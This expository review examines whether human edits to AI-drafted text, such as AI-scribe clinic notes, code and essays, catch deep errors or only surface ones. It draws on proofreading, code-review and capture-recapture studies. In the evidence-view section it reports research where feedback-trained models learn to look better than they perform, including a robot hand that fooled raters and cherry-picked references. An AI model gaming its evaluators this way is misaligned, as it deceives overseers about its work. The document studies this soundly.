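# Whether human corrections of AI text catch deep errors or only visible ones

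## Kinds of error, and how to count the ones a corrector misses

People correct a lot of machine-written text before anyone relies on it. Doctors edit and sign clinic notes that an "AI scribe" drafted from the conversation with the patient, translators revise machine translations, and programmers review code that a model wrote. Developers can also train or score a model on the changes people make to its drafts, which is called edit-based supervision. They either have the model imitate the corrected text or treat that text as better than the original.

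Expert corrections are attractive because they accumulate as a by-product of ordinary work, but they are an imperfect guide to what was wrong with the draft. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no support in the material the model had been given, such as something the doctor knew but nobody said aloud. Correctors can also leave errors in place. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) allows for users who improve a draft only partly, and whatever they leave unchanged looks like approved text in the record. If correctors fix spelling but miss wrong doses, a model trained on their edits gets good evidence about spelling but misleading evidence that the doses were correct.

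### Surface errors and deep errors

Suppose an AI scribe drafts this (invented) note:

> Mrs. K. returns for follow-up of her blood presure. Her home readings, which she takes at home, are improved on before. Continue lisinopril 40 mg once daily. Recheck in three months.

Mrs. K. in fact takes 10 mg of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and during the visit she told the doctor that penicillin gives her hives.

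Anyone who can spell will see "presure", and a reader with an ear for repetition can catch the clumsy second sentence from the note alone. The wrong dose is harder to catch because forty milligrams is an ordinary dose of lisinopril, so a pharmacist who had only the note would have no reason to question it. Finding that error takes the prescription, a recording or a memory of the visit. The allergy was left out, so there are no wrong words to notice. A reader has to think to ask whether Mrs. K. has allergies, and then needs a source for the answer.

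The typo and the clumsy sentence are surface errors, which are faults of form that a reader can notice from the text itself. The mistakes with the dose and the allergy are deep errors, which are faults in what a text says, does or leaves out. A reader finds these only through understanding, a source or outside evidence. The missing allergy is also an omission, a deep error in which something needed is absent.

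An attentive reader can catch some deep errors just by understanding the text. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, planted one in a passage about a mountain. The sentence gives snow as a reason why the ice moves downhill, but says the snow is "never" building up. Even the closest reading of the note, however, won't reveal Mrs. K.'s dose.

Working scribes make mistakes like the invented ones. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. It wrote a 145 mg strength as 160 mg, and a prawn allergy as "nil known". Ten of the 46 errors were omissions, but the allergy counted as wrong content because the record had an entry for allergies. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators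 found inaccuracies in notes from most of the scribe systems the province later approved. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the audit found that 12 of 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed details about the patient's mental health. The tests date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current scribes. Physicians also objected, JMIR reported, that the audit took no account of the doctor's duty to review each note. The force of that objection depends on how well doctors can find wrong drugs and missing details, which are deep errors.

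### Noticing, evidence and harm

Errors differ in how noticeable they are, how much evidence a reader needs to find them, and how much damage they do if they stay. These are separate questions, so a surface error can be serious and a deep one can be minor. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that a scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". Anyone who reads the line will notice the error, but if nobody reads it, the medicine will be missing from the record.

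In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis checked 356 AI-drafted notes. They recorded each error's type separately from its risk, which they rated from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). They reported omissions in 64 notes, rating 28 of these 1 and only 7 of them 4 or 5. They reported invented content in fewer notes, 41, but rated 9 of those 4 or 5. One note included advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave, which was rated 0, while a wrong dose in a treatment plan was rated 4. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so these counts leave out anything that both the AI and the doctor forgot, such as an allergy.

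Finding an error is also different from fixing it. Shafto gave 48 adults passages with 24 planted errors each, and marked the errors in half of the passages with bold italics. Readers missed 39% of the errors in the unmarked passages, but got only 7% wrong when the errors were marked and they just had to fix them. Finding these errors was much harder than fixing them, though readers could fix them using only the passage and their knowledge of English. Someone who suspects the 40 mg in Mrs. K.'s note is wrong, but has no prescription to check, may well guess and change it to 20.

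A corrector can also damage a sound text. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tests AI models for this in code, scoring whether a model fixes a bug separately from whether it rewrites more than the fix requires. A reviewer who can only accept or reject makes the equivalent mistake by rejecting correct work, which is a false alarm. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of computer-chip designs. The models missed few bugs, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. A reviewer that rejected everything would miss no bugs, so a count of errors caught means little without a count of false alarms.

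### Catch rate and mix of corrections

A corrector who fixes 30 of a text's 100 surface errors and 10 of its 20 deep ones has caught 30% of the surface errors and 50% of the deep ones. Surface errors still make up 75% of the 40 corrections, because the text contained more of them. That share therefore doesn't show that the corrector mostly sees surface errors.

The 75% is the mix of corrections: the share of each error type among the corrections made. The 30% and the 50% are catch rates: the share of the errors present that the corrector found (statisticians call this recall). The same mix can come from a corrector with the opposite strengths, if the text is different:

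| | Surface errors fixed / present | Deep errors fixed / present | Surface share of corrections | Catch rate, surface | Catch rate, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 30 / 100 | 10 / 20 | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| Text B | 30 / 40 | 10 / 100 | 75% | 75% | 10% |

To calculate catch rates from the mix of corrected errors, one has to know how many errors of each type the text originally contained. If the text holds S surface and D deep errors and the corrector fixes s and d of them, the deep catch rate divided by the surface catch rate is (d/s) × (S/D). The edit record gives d/s but not S/D. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) reports a mix of this sort, in which 75% of the defects found in review did not affect what the software visibly does.

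Measures of how much a person changed are even further from a catch rate. The scribe vendor in the Davis pilot counted words and found that physicians changed a median of 9% of them and left 14.9% of notes untouched. In Mrs. K.'s note, smoothing the clumsy sentence might change six or seven words, while correcting the dose changes one number. Counting words therefore gives more weight to style edits. Jeong and colleagues instead count "atomic edits", each the smallest change made with a single intention, so a recast sentence and a corrected dose count equally. This method still leaves S and D unknown.

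### Planting errors

The direct way to know how many errors a text contains is to plant them. Shafto could count the missed errors because she had planted every one. Researchers call these seeded errors, and they can also use them to estimate how many other errors a text contains. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a document, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. If the reviewer catches genuine errors at the same 75% rate, the document had 40 genuine errors, and the reviewer missed 10.

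The method depends on that condition. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's use in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills, and reports a 1984 objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

Recent comparisons mostly support Musa, although they test AI reviewers and not people. *RTLReviewBench* tested models on real and planted bugs in the same chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, perhaps because a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in model-generated code that looks right. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of AI code review, the models' F1 score, which rewards finding bugs and penalizes false alarms, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066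 on real ones. The planted bugs in that study were short and familiar, and came one at a time. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI review systems also did worse on real mistakes in scientific papers than on planted contradictions. Human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not follow coherently from the neighboring sentences, which should have made those easier to spot.

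Other evidence suggests that synthetic bugs can resemble real ones. Eleven Python programmers in *SWE-Synth* (2025) tried to tell the two apart and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Expert judges in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark* did not reliably separate them either. But the *SWE-Synth* programmers saw each bug next to its fix and an error log, so their guesses show that a good synthetic bug looks natural once someone has pointed it out. A catch rate depends on whether synthetic bugs are as hard to find as real ones, which this comparison did not test.

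Better designs reduce the problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants four types of error in scientific papers at three levels, from subtle to blatant, and includes a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms. But the levels are comparable only within a type, so a "subtle" citation error may be easier or harder to find than a "subtle" mathematical one. Briand and colleagues instead used errors that people really made, in requirements documents (descriptions of what a piece of software must do) whose original defects had been removed and then restored. These defects are natural, but they include only those that somebody had already found.

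### Estimating from two reviewers

The other approach leaves the text alone and compares two people who read it separately. If one finds n1 errors, the other finds n2, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Biologists use the same formula to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In an example from Plus Magazine, one reader finds 32 errors and a second finds 23, with 16 in common. The second reader finds 16 of the first reader's 32, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If that rate holds for the whole text, the second reader's 23 errors are half of the total, so the total is 46. The readers find 32 + 23 − 16 = 39 different errors, leaving about 7 that neither finds.

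Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out George Pólya's argument and proves that the estimate of missed errors is usually close for texts with many errors. The proof assumes that readers work independently and that a given reader is equally likely to find any error. For small numbers of errors, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a corrected version of the estimate by Chapman, but this kind of correction doesn't help when some errors are hard for every reader to find.

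To see why, take a text with 100 easy errors, each of which either reader has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average:

| | Present | Found by each reader | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 100 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Hard errors | 100 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| All together | 200 | 90 | 65 | about 125 |

The readers have found 115 different errors and 85 are left, nearly all of them hard, but the pooled estimate implies that only about 10 are left. The two lists overlap heavily because both readers found the easy errors, and the more the lists overlap, the fewer remaining errors the formula gives. Errors that neither reader could find have no effect on the estimate. If two proofreaders without Mrs. K.'s prescription agreed on every correction to her note, the formula would put the number of remaining errors at zero.

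Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, made the same point about repeated readings. Typos like "adn" and "hte" are easy to catch, misspellings in a long German journal title are harder, and wrong cross-references between equations are harder still. If the chance of detection varies between errors around an average of 90%, but the estimate assumes it is the same for all of them, the true number of errors left after four readings can be 22 times the estimate. (Tierney's table gives the standard deviation behind that figure as 0.05, but the parameters printed beside it work out to about 0.10.) He proposed sorting errors into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. In the table above, this works on average but is unreliable in any single trial, because the estimate for hard errors depends on one shared find. With two shared finds the estimate drops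 from 100 to 50, and with none it is undefined.

In practice the estimates tend to be low. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which groups of six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected. Most of the estimates were too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none was accurate enough to use. Estimates can also be too high when reviewers specialize, because if one checks figures and the other checks grammar, their lists hardly overlap. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used naturally occurring defects in documents from a student software project, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

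## Three views of what human correctors catch

If Mrs. K.'s doctor signs the note with 40 mg still in it, the doctor may have skimmed the note for anything that looked wrong, may not have known or cared enough to question the dose, or may have had nothing to compare it with. Each explanation reflects a general view of what correctors catch, though many people who work on the question hold a mixture of the three.

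### The surface view

On the surface view, correctors mostly fix what is easy to notice and leave deep errors in place. The main argument is that checking facts takes much longer than checking form. If it takes three seconds to read a sentence for form and forty to check a fact against a recording of the visit, a note with 20 sentences and 15 facts takes one minute to check for form and ten minutes to check for accuracy. A doctor with two minutes can read the whole note for form but check only one fact. Readers can also notice surface errors without looking for them, whereas the doctor has to decide to check a dose.

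Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, apply this reasoning to annotators, the people developers pay to rate a model's answers. They argue that annotators look for shortcuts, and so rely more on properties like fluency than on factuality, which takes more effort to check. They also suspect that annotators' first impression of an answer affects how they judge its individual faults. If so, annotators are more likely to miss a false statement in a well-written answer than in a clumsy one.

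The way developers pay annotators can make this worse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reviews the standard method of training models on people's ratings and notes that evaluators often earn a fee per example, which rewards cutting corners. It also says corrections take more effort than most other kinds of feedback and depend on the evaluator's skill.

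In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), the Microsoft engineers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford argued a related point, that colleagues who review each other's code often miss the functional defects that should block a change. Only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. Reviewing also took each developer an average of six hours a week and interrupted people's own work.

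The 15% figure is a share of the comments, not the share of errors that reviewers caught. Some maintainability comments also go beyond surface errors, because a reviewer has to understand a program well to see that its design will be hard to extend.

Under the surface view, correctors could still find many more deep errors if someone paid for the time. Hosking and colleagues hope that a selected pool of trained annotators with better incentives would partly solve the problem. Supporters of the expertise view think many professionals already have the training and the incentives.

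### The expertise view

The expertise view is that knowledgeable people who are responsible for a text do fix its deep errors. Their knowledge lets them make some checks with little effort. If the note had said 400 mg of lisinopril, a pharmacist would have noticed without looking anything up, because that is several times the maximum dose. Responsibility affects which checks are worth making. A doctor who signs a note could get into far more trouble over a wrong dose than over a typo, so a doctor with two minutes has good reason to check the dose first and let the spelling go.

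*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* relies on a version of the responsibility argument. It assumes that users' edits are of reasonable quality because users need the result, whereas ratings from hired annotators typically need a quality check. In its setup, each draft has an edit cost, which is zero if the user changes nothing and rises with the amount changed, and training aims to keep this cost low. This works well if users change whatever is wrong, but a note with an overlooked 40 mg has as low an edit cost as a correct one.

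*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) also counts an AI answer as "already correct" when an editor leaves it unmodified. The paper develops a method for choosing which answers to send to an expensive editor. That editor can be a human expert, a stronger AI system, or the same system with more information, so how reliably an unmodified answer is correct depends on what the editor knows.

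In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) argue for using expert edits as training data. Developers usually ask annotators to choose between two answers, but these may differ in many ways and both be poor, so the choice reveals little about what is wrong with either. An edit shows where the fault is and how to repair it. Chakrabarty and colleagues hired 18 professional writers to edit AI-written fiction and creative nonfiction, citing earlier research which found that experts revise more systematically than novices. But they targeted faults that are visible in the paragraph itself, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition, and skill at spotting these is little help in catching a medication dose that is plausible but wrong.

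*HelpSteer3* (2025), which had more than 7,000 annotators, divided the work differently. Some annotators wrote feedback on a model's answers, and separate groups edited the answers to follow it. Whether the editors fixed a deep error therefore depended partly on whether someone else had found it.

In medicine, Jeong and colleagues describe clinicians' edits as "in theory, ideal supervision" because they show the gap between what the model wrote and what a clinician would accept, but they add that clinicians often use information the model never had. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) offers some support for the expertise view. In that study, human reviewers of instruction files for AI agents devoted a larger share of their comments to missing content than AI reviewers did.

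Official rules reflect the expertise view too. Under the European Union's AI Act, organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), human review means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examine the substance of the text. Checking spelling or grammar isn't enough, and fact-checking is a minimum requirement. This goes beyond an expert's careful reading, because checking a fact often means consulting a source.

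England's National Health Service (NHS) takes a similar approach to AI scribes. Under its guidance, professionals remain fully responsible for the accuracy of records and must check and correct a scribe's output before adding it to one, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending letters with a line saying that a professional has reviewed the letter and "takes responsibility for the content". Such rules make it clear who is responsible for an error, but they reduce errors only if that responsibility makes people check more carefully.

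### The evidence view

On the evidence view, whether correctors catch an error depends mostly on whether they have and use the evidence that exposes it, and much less on how deep the error is. A receptionist with Mrs. K.'s prescription open can catch the wrong dose by comparing two numbers, while a pharmacist with only the note can't. Expertise also counts as evidence, since knowing the maximum dose exposes 400 mg. The doctor's advantage in catching 40 mg is having been at the visit, though the doctor's memory of it will fade.

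Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the best general argument for this view, although they write about advice from AI systems, not correction. They argue that an AI's explanations often fail to help people decide whether to accept its advice because an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the advice. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Checking this from scratch means searching the maze, but if the AI also draws its path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A list of the features that most influenced the AI's answer usually offers no such check. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick. A link from a dose to the prescription likewise makes the dose easy to check.

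The maze also suggests why omissions are hard to catch. A drawn path can prove that there is a way through, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a doctor can confirm a dose from one line of the transcript, but would have to go through the whole visit to confirm that the note has left nothing out.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that asking an AI system whether a clinical note is missing anything gives it nothing to check, because "an omission leaves no text to point at". They propose listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. It is less clear that omissions are especially hard for human experts to catch. In a study they cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors.

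Developers have also acted on the evidence view. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that searched the web and collected references for its answers, partly so that people could judge the answers more accurately. The reasoning was that it is much easier to judge whether a set of sources supports a claim than to judge an arbitrary claim. But the procedure gave the model an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even when those references didn't fairly reflect the evidence. A corrector who sees only the sources the model chose may miss an error that other sources would expose.

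Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017) also challenges the expertise view. They watched historians with doctorates, professional fact checkers and students evaluate websites. The historians, like the students, often fell for features of a site that are easy to manipulate.

The words "and uses" weaken the evidence view. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that people who have all the information but too little time or attention may in effect see only part of it. That is true, but if every missed error is taken to show that the corrector didn't use the evidence, no result could count against the view. For a fair test, researchers have to decide in advance who gets the source, and then count the errors each group misses.

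Some errors are also hard to find even when all the evidence is in front of the corrector, such as a subtle security flaw in a short program. The same paper treats this as a separate problem, more fundamental than a lack of time or information. People can judge difficult work badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. The expertise view explains these cases better, because the corrector lacks the ability to understand what is on the page.

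Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of the evidence view for training in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They prove that when people giving feedback see only part of what a model did, training under certain conditions produces a model that makes its performance look better than it is, or that does unnecessary things to impress them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a simple case. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because people couldn't tell this from moving toward the object.

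### What the views predict

In practice the views lead to different expectations:

| | Surface view | Expertise view | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Correctors catch more surface errors than deep ones, even when the text alone exposes both | Knowledgeable, responsible correctors catch most deep errors | Correctors catch deep errors when they have the evidence, and miss them when they don't |
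| Experts and novices | Small difference when time is short | Large difference on deep errors | Experts do better only where their knowledge exposes the error |
| Fluent AI drafts | Correctors miss more deep errors, because nothing looks wrong | Experts are hard to fool | Fluency matters little to someone checking against a source |
| Model trained on edits | Better form, with deep errors left in place | Better form and substance | Fewer errors of the kinds correctors could check, but invented details where edits used evidence the model lacks |

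Proofreading is a good test of the surface view because the text often contains everything the reader needs to find an error. If readers catch contradictions within a passage as often as misspellings, the surface view is wrong about those readers. If they miss contradictions more often, lack of access to evidence can't be the reason.

In code review, some of the evidence of errors is outside the code being reviewed, in other files or in what the program does when it runs. The surface view predicts that reviewers will mostly find faults of naming and layout. The expertise view predicts that reviewers who know the code base will also find functional bugs. The evidence view predicts that even these reviewers will miss bugs that appear only when the program runs.

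The expertise and evidence views conflict most sharply over peer review and fact-checking. An invented reference or an altered figure may look entirely plausible, and the two views differ on whether an expert who reads closely will find more of these errors than a novice who looks up the source.

People correcting AI drafts may treat clumsy writing as a warning sign. If they do, polishing a draft's prose alone will make them miss more of its deep errors. This effect should be weaker when they check each statement against a source.

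Knowledge and responsibility need separate tests, since a patient correcting a letter about their own care has a lot at stake but may know little medicine. One test is to give experts and novices the same text, time and sources. Another is to compare correctors who must sign the result with equally knowledgeable ones who don't have to. Under the surface view, signing will help only if it makes people put more effort into checking.

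Researchers can test these views by counting a model's deep errors before and after it is trained on edits. They would count errors that can be corrected from the model's input separately from those whose correction depends on something only the corrector knew. The surface view predicts little change in either group, and the expertise view predicts fewer deep errors overall. The evidence view predicts improvement in the first group but more made-up content in the second.

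The views also imply different remedies. If the surface view is right, more time or better pay should raise the catch rate for deep errors, and if the evidence view is right, a source document should help more. A checklist could help on either view, since it might remind Mrs. K.'s doctor to look for allergies, though it wouldn't supply the answer.

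## Proofreading: spelling, grammar and meaning

People looking for errors miss errors of meaning far more often than misspellings, even when the page contains almost everything they need to find them. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Shafto, which compared 24 adults aged 18 to 24 with 24 aged 64 to 79. Each person corrected four passages of about 350 words on paper. Two were easy narratives and two were harder passages from psychology texts. Every passage contained eight misspellings ("broght"), eight grammar errors, such as a verb that didn't agree with its subject, and eight errors of meaning. Shafto created the errors of meaning by replacing a word with one that spoiled the sense, such as "moon" for "sun", or by swapping two words in a sentence.

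Only the errors of meaning are deep, and finding them took no outside source. Readers did worst on them whether or not bold italics marked the errors:

| Type of error | Found and corrected when unmarked | Corrected when marked |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 76% | about 92% |
| Grammar | 63% | about 82% |
| Meaning | 39% | about 76% |

(Shafto reports how much marking raised each rate. The right-hand column adds those gains to the rates for unmarked errors.)

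When errors weren't marked, readers did 37 percentage points better on spelling than on meaning. Marking the errors shrank the gap to about 16 points, so more than half of the original gap came from failing to notice errors of meaning. The 7% failure rate on marked errors slightly understates how often readers failed, because it counts only wrong corrections. Readers corrected 83% of the marked errors properly, so they presumably left about a tenth alone.

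Passage difficulty made no significant difference overall, but age did. The younger adults corrected 66% of the unmarked errors and the older adults 53%. The older group did just as well on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, and this gap was clearer in the hard passages. Shafto's explanation is that readers recognize a misspelled word automatically, but need attention to connect several words and see that they don't fit together. Earlier experiments fit this explanation, since background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on context but not at finding misspellings.

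This supports the surface view, but not its main argument, which was that checking facts takes too long. Shafto's readers missed most of the errors of meaning even though they didn't have to look anything up and had seven minutes for each passage, compared with a minute and a half in an earlier experiment.

People with larger vocabularies corrected more errors, with a correlation of 0.46 after allowing for age. The older adults did worse than the younger ones despite having larger vocabularies. This gap may partly reflect familiarity with the topic, because the younger adults were probably Oxford undergraduates, and any who studied psychology would have known the subject of the hard passages.

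### Seeing the expected word

Readers use the words they have just read to predict the next one, and they seem to look less carefully at a word they expected. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016) reports three experiments that tested whether this makes them miss misspellings. Students at the University of Pittsburgh read a 14-page version of the Wikipedia entry on former US vice president Al Gore. It had 40 misspelled words, 10 repeated words and 10 missing words.

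Some students saw a misspelling in a sentence that made the word predictable, and others saw it in a sentence that didn't. The misspelling "systim" came after "solar" in one version and after "cosmos" in another. Harris and Perfetti had checked the sentences by asking other people to fill in the missing word. At least half of them supplied the right word in the predictable sentences, and at most one in ten did so in the others.

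In the first experiment, students caught about 86% of the misspellings in unpredictable words and 80% of those in predictable ones. The difference was in the same direction in the other two experiments, although in the third it was not reliable across the set of words. These results suggest that Mrs. K.'s "presure" is easier to miss because it follows "blood", which makes the word predictable.

Six points is a small effect. The type of error mattered much more, and so did the instructions, which were all that changed between the experiments:

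| Instructions | Students analyzed | Misspellings caught | Repeated words caught | Missing words caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 71 | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Find as many errors as possible | 52 | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Understand the text, and circle any errors you notice | 49 | 71% | 31% | 34% |

The missing words were small, like the "on" in "gathered on the White House lawn". Leaving one out is a surface error that anyone who reads the sentence word by word will see. Yet students caught only about half of them, which is much closer to the rate for Shafto's errors of meaning than to the rate for misspellings. Correctors may fix what is easy to notice, but that leaves out plenty of surface errors.

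Students found barely more misspellings when they didn't need to understand the text. Removing the emphasis on errors had a larger effect, and it made their performance worse. The harm was greater than the bottom row shows, because Harris and Perfetti left out 14 students who circled nothing. A doctor who reads a scribe's note mainly to check that it covers the visit is somewhat like the students in the third group.

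Prediction alone doesn't explain why people miss errors of meaning. On a simple account, a reader who expects "sun" should notice "moon" because it is unexpected. Readers miss such an error only if the wrong word is close enough to the right one.

### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, though most of them know that the ark in the Bible was Noah's. Psychologists call such mistakes semantic illusions. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts the first experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Across four questions like the one about Moses, people still gave the tempting answer 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge. When the question became a statement to judge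 true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

Changing the name showed how close a wrong word has to be. Nobody fell for a version in which Nixon took the animals on board, while biblical names kept the illusion alive. (Accounts of this third experiment disagree about how strongly. Speckmann and Unkelbach again give 52.3%, but a table by Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, gives 35.8% for the basic version.)

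The leading explanation is partial matching. People compare the gist of a sentence with what they remember, and stop checking once enough of it fits. "Animals", "two of each kind" and "ark" all fit the story, and Moses is a plausible character in it.

Readers can miss a contradiction even between two adjacent words. Büttner's table of 20 years of these experiments includes a 1993 one in which Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury "the surviving dead". Only 23% noticed the problem. In another of their experiments, which asked about burying survivors, 80% noticed when the accident was a bicycle crash but only 26% when it was a plane crash, presumably because a plane crash makes people think of burials. The people in the second experiment weren't proofreading, since the question came in a short questionnaire about social issues, but they needed no special knowledge to spot the error.

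These results count against the version of the evidence view that says people catch an error once they have the facts. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people online 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted like the one about Moses. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form." People chose the tempting answer to more than half of the distorted questions. Afterward the researchers asked about each key fact directly, for instance which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. When they counted only the questions where a person knew the fact, the rate fell by two points, to 52%.

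Refreshing people's memory doesn't help much either. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit that Büttner lists, participants fell for 31% of the distorted questions when they had studied the relevant facts beforehand and 35% when they hadn't. The doctor who remembers that Mrs. K. takes 10 mg could read "lisinopril 40 mg once daily", recognize the drug and the schedule, and miss the wrong dose.

People might be more careful if they had something to lose. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this with 315 students, some of whom won 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. The students playing for money fell for about 40% of the distorted questions, and the others fell for 48%. That is a modest gain for stakes of up to 12 euros, though we can infer little from it about what a doctor would do with a patient's safety and a professional license at stake. Telling people exactly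 what to check may work better. When van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked participants to judge whether questions were accurately phrased, those told to put accuracy first missed 18% of the distortions, and those told to balance accuracy with speed missed 33%, according to Büttner's table.

Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, report three studies of how a typo or missing word affects whether people notice an error of meaning in the same sentence. The typo or missing word seemed to distract people from the error of meaning, and there was no clear evidence that noticing the typo or missing word made them read more deeply. If the same thing happens in longer texts, a doctor who stops to fix "presure" may be less likely to question a wrong dose.

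### Fourteen versions of one essay

To correct an error, people have to notice it and also think it is theirs to fix. Harwood (2018), in *What do proofreaders of student writing do to a master's essay?*, paid 14 people who proofread for university students in Britain to correct the same essay, talking aloud as they worked. The essay, by a Chinese student, was about whether teachers should correct grammar in a second language, and it had barely passed. The proofreaders were given about 1,800 words of it to correct. All the errors were the student's own, which made the task more natural than Shafto's, but nobody knows exactly how many there were, so the results can't give a catch rate.

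The proofreaders each made between 113 and 472 interventions. Of roughly 2,600 additions, deletions, substitutions and rewrites, all but 58 involved five words or fewer. Small changes can still affect meaning, since one word can reverse a claim, but few of the proofreaders were recasting the argument.

The totals don't reliably show what each proofreader noticed. The proofreader Harwood calls Moira had the lowest total, 113 interventions, and 84 of them were comments or marks, such as "WW" for "wrong word", that left the correction to the student. Jackie had the highest total and left no comments.

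One student's sentence shows the difference. It said that error correction became influential in academic writing "because" multiple choice, "spot dictation" and "comment" were the main parts of Chinese examinations. The grammar was faulty, and the reason didn't make sense. One proofreader, Jackie, made 14 changes that made the sentence much more fluent, but she kept the "because" and didn't explain spot dictation. Another, Helena, changed nothing and underlined the whole sentence as unclear. A third, Ana, corrected one verb and told the student to rewrite the paragraph and describe the teaching context. If work were measured by words changed, Jackie would seem to have done nearly all of it, although Helena and Ana had identified the deeper problem.

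Helena had seen more faults than she was willing to fix. She thought it unethical to do a student's work, and said of weak writers, "As long as they get the message across, leave it like that." Many professionals set similar limits. Harwood describes a survey in which Kruger and Bevan-Dye asked South African editors and translators about copyediting student texts and working on their style, structure and content. Most respondents accepted most copyediting and style tasks but rejected most tasks involving structure or content.

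A corrector may have the time, knowledge and evidence to fix a deep error but leave it because fixing it isn't part of the job, a case that none of the three views quite covers. This might apply to a freelancer paid to polish an AI-written report, but not to doctors correcting their own notes. Anyone who uses such edits to judge a model would need to know what the corrector agreed to do.

Some of Harwood's proofreaders also made the essay worse. The student had distinguished selective feedback, in which a teacher corrects the most serious and frequent errors, from comprehensive feedback. Adrian, one of the proofreaders, tidied the grammar, but his smoother sentence wrongly described selective feedback as comprehensive. Another, Andy, deleted the mention of comprehensive feedback and, a few lines later, the mention of indirect feedback. The student's original was clumsy, but a reader could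 still work out the distinction between selective and comprehensive feedback, which both proofreaders' edits removed.

The distinction was on the page, and Harwood had supplied an internet connection and a copy of the article that the essay discussed, so lack of evidence doesn't explain these mistakes well. Adrian and Andy seem not to have understood what they were editing, which fits the expertise view. Only one of the 14 had any formal training in proofreading, and several knew nothing about the essay's subject.

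Harwood also describes a smaller study by Rebuck, in which 11 proofreaders corrected short excerpts from master's dissertations. One changed a correct "its" to "it's". Another made only four changes, all wrong, and was "generally positive" about the result when Rebuck asked. So a corrector's confidence may not help much in deciding which edits to trust.

### Correcting one's own text

Writers often say that they can't see their own mistakes, and some experimental evidence supports this. Students who spent half an hour writing an essay and proofread it 20 minutes later found fewer errors in it than in an unfamiliar essay by someone else. But students who first read a clean copy of another person's essay found more errors in that essay than in an unfamiliar one. A further experiment with a two-week gap suggested that students missed errors in their own essays because they were extremely familiar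 with them, rather than because they had written them.

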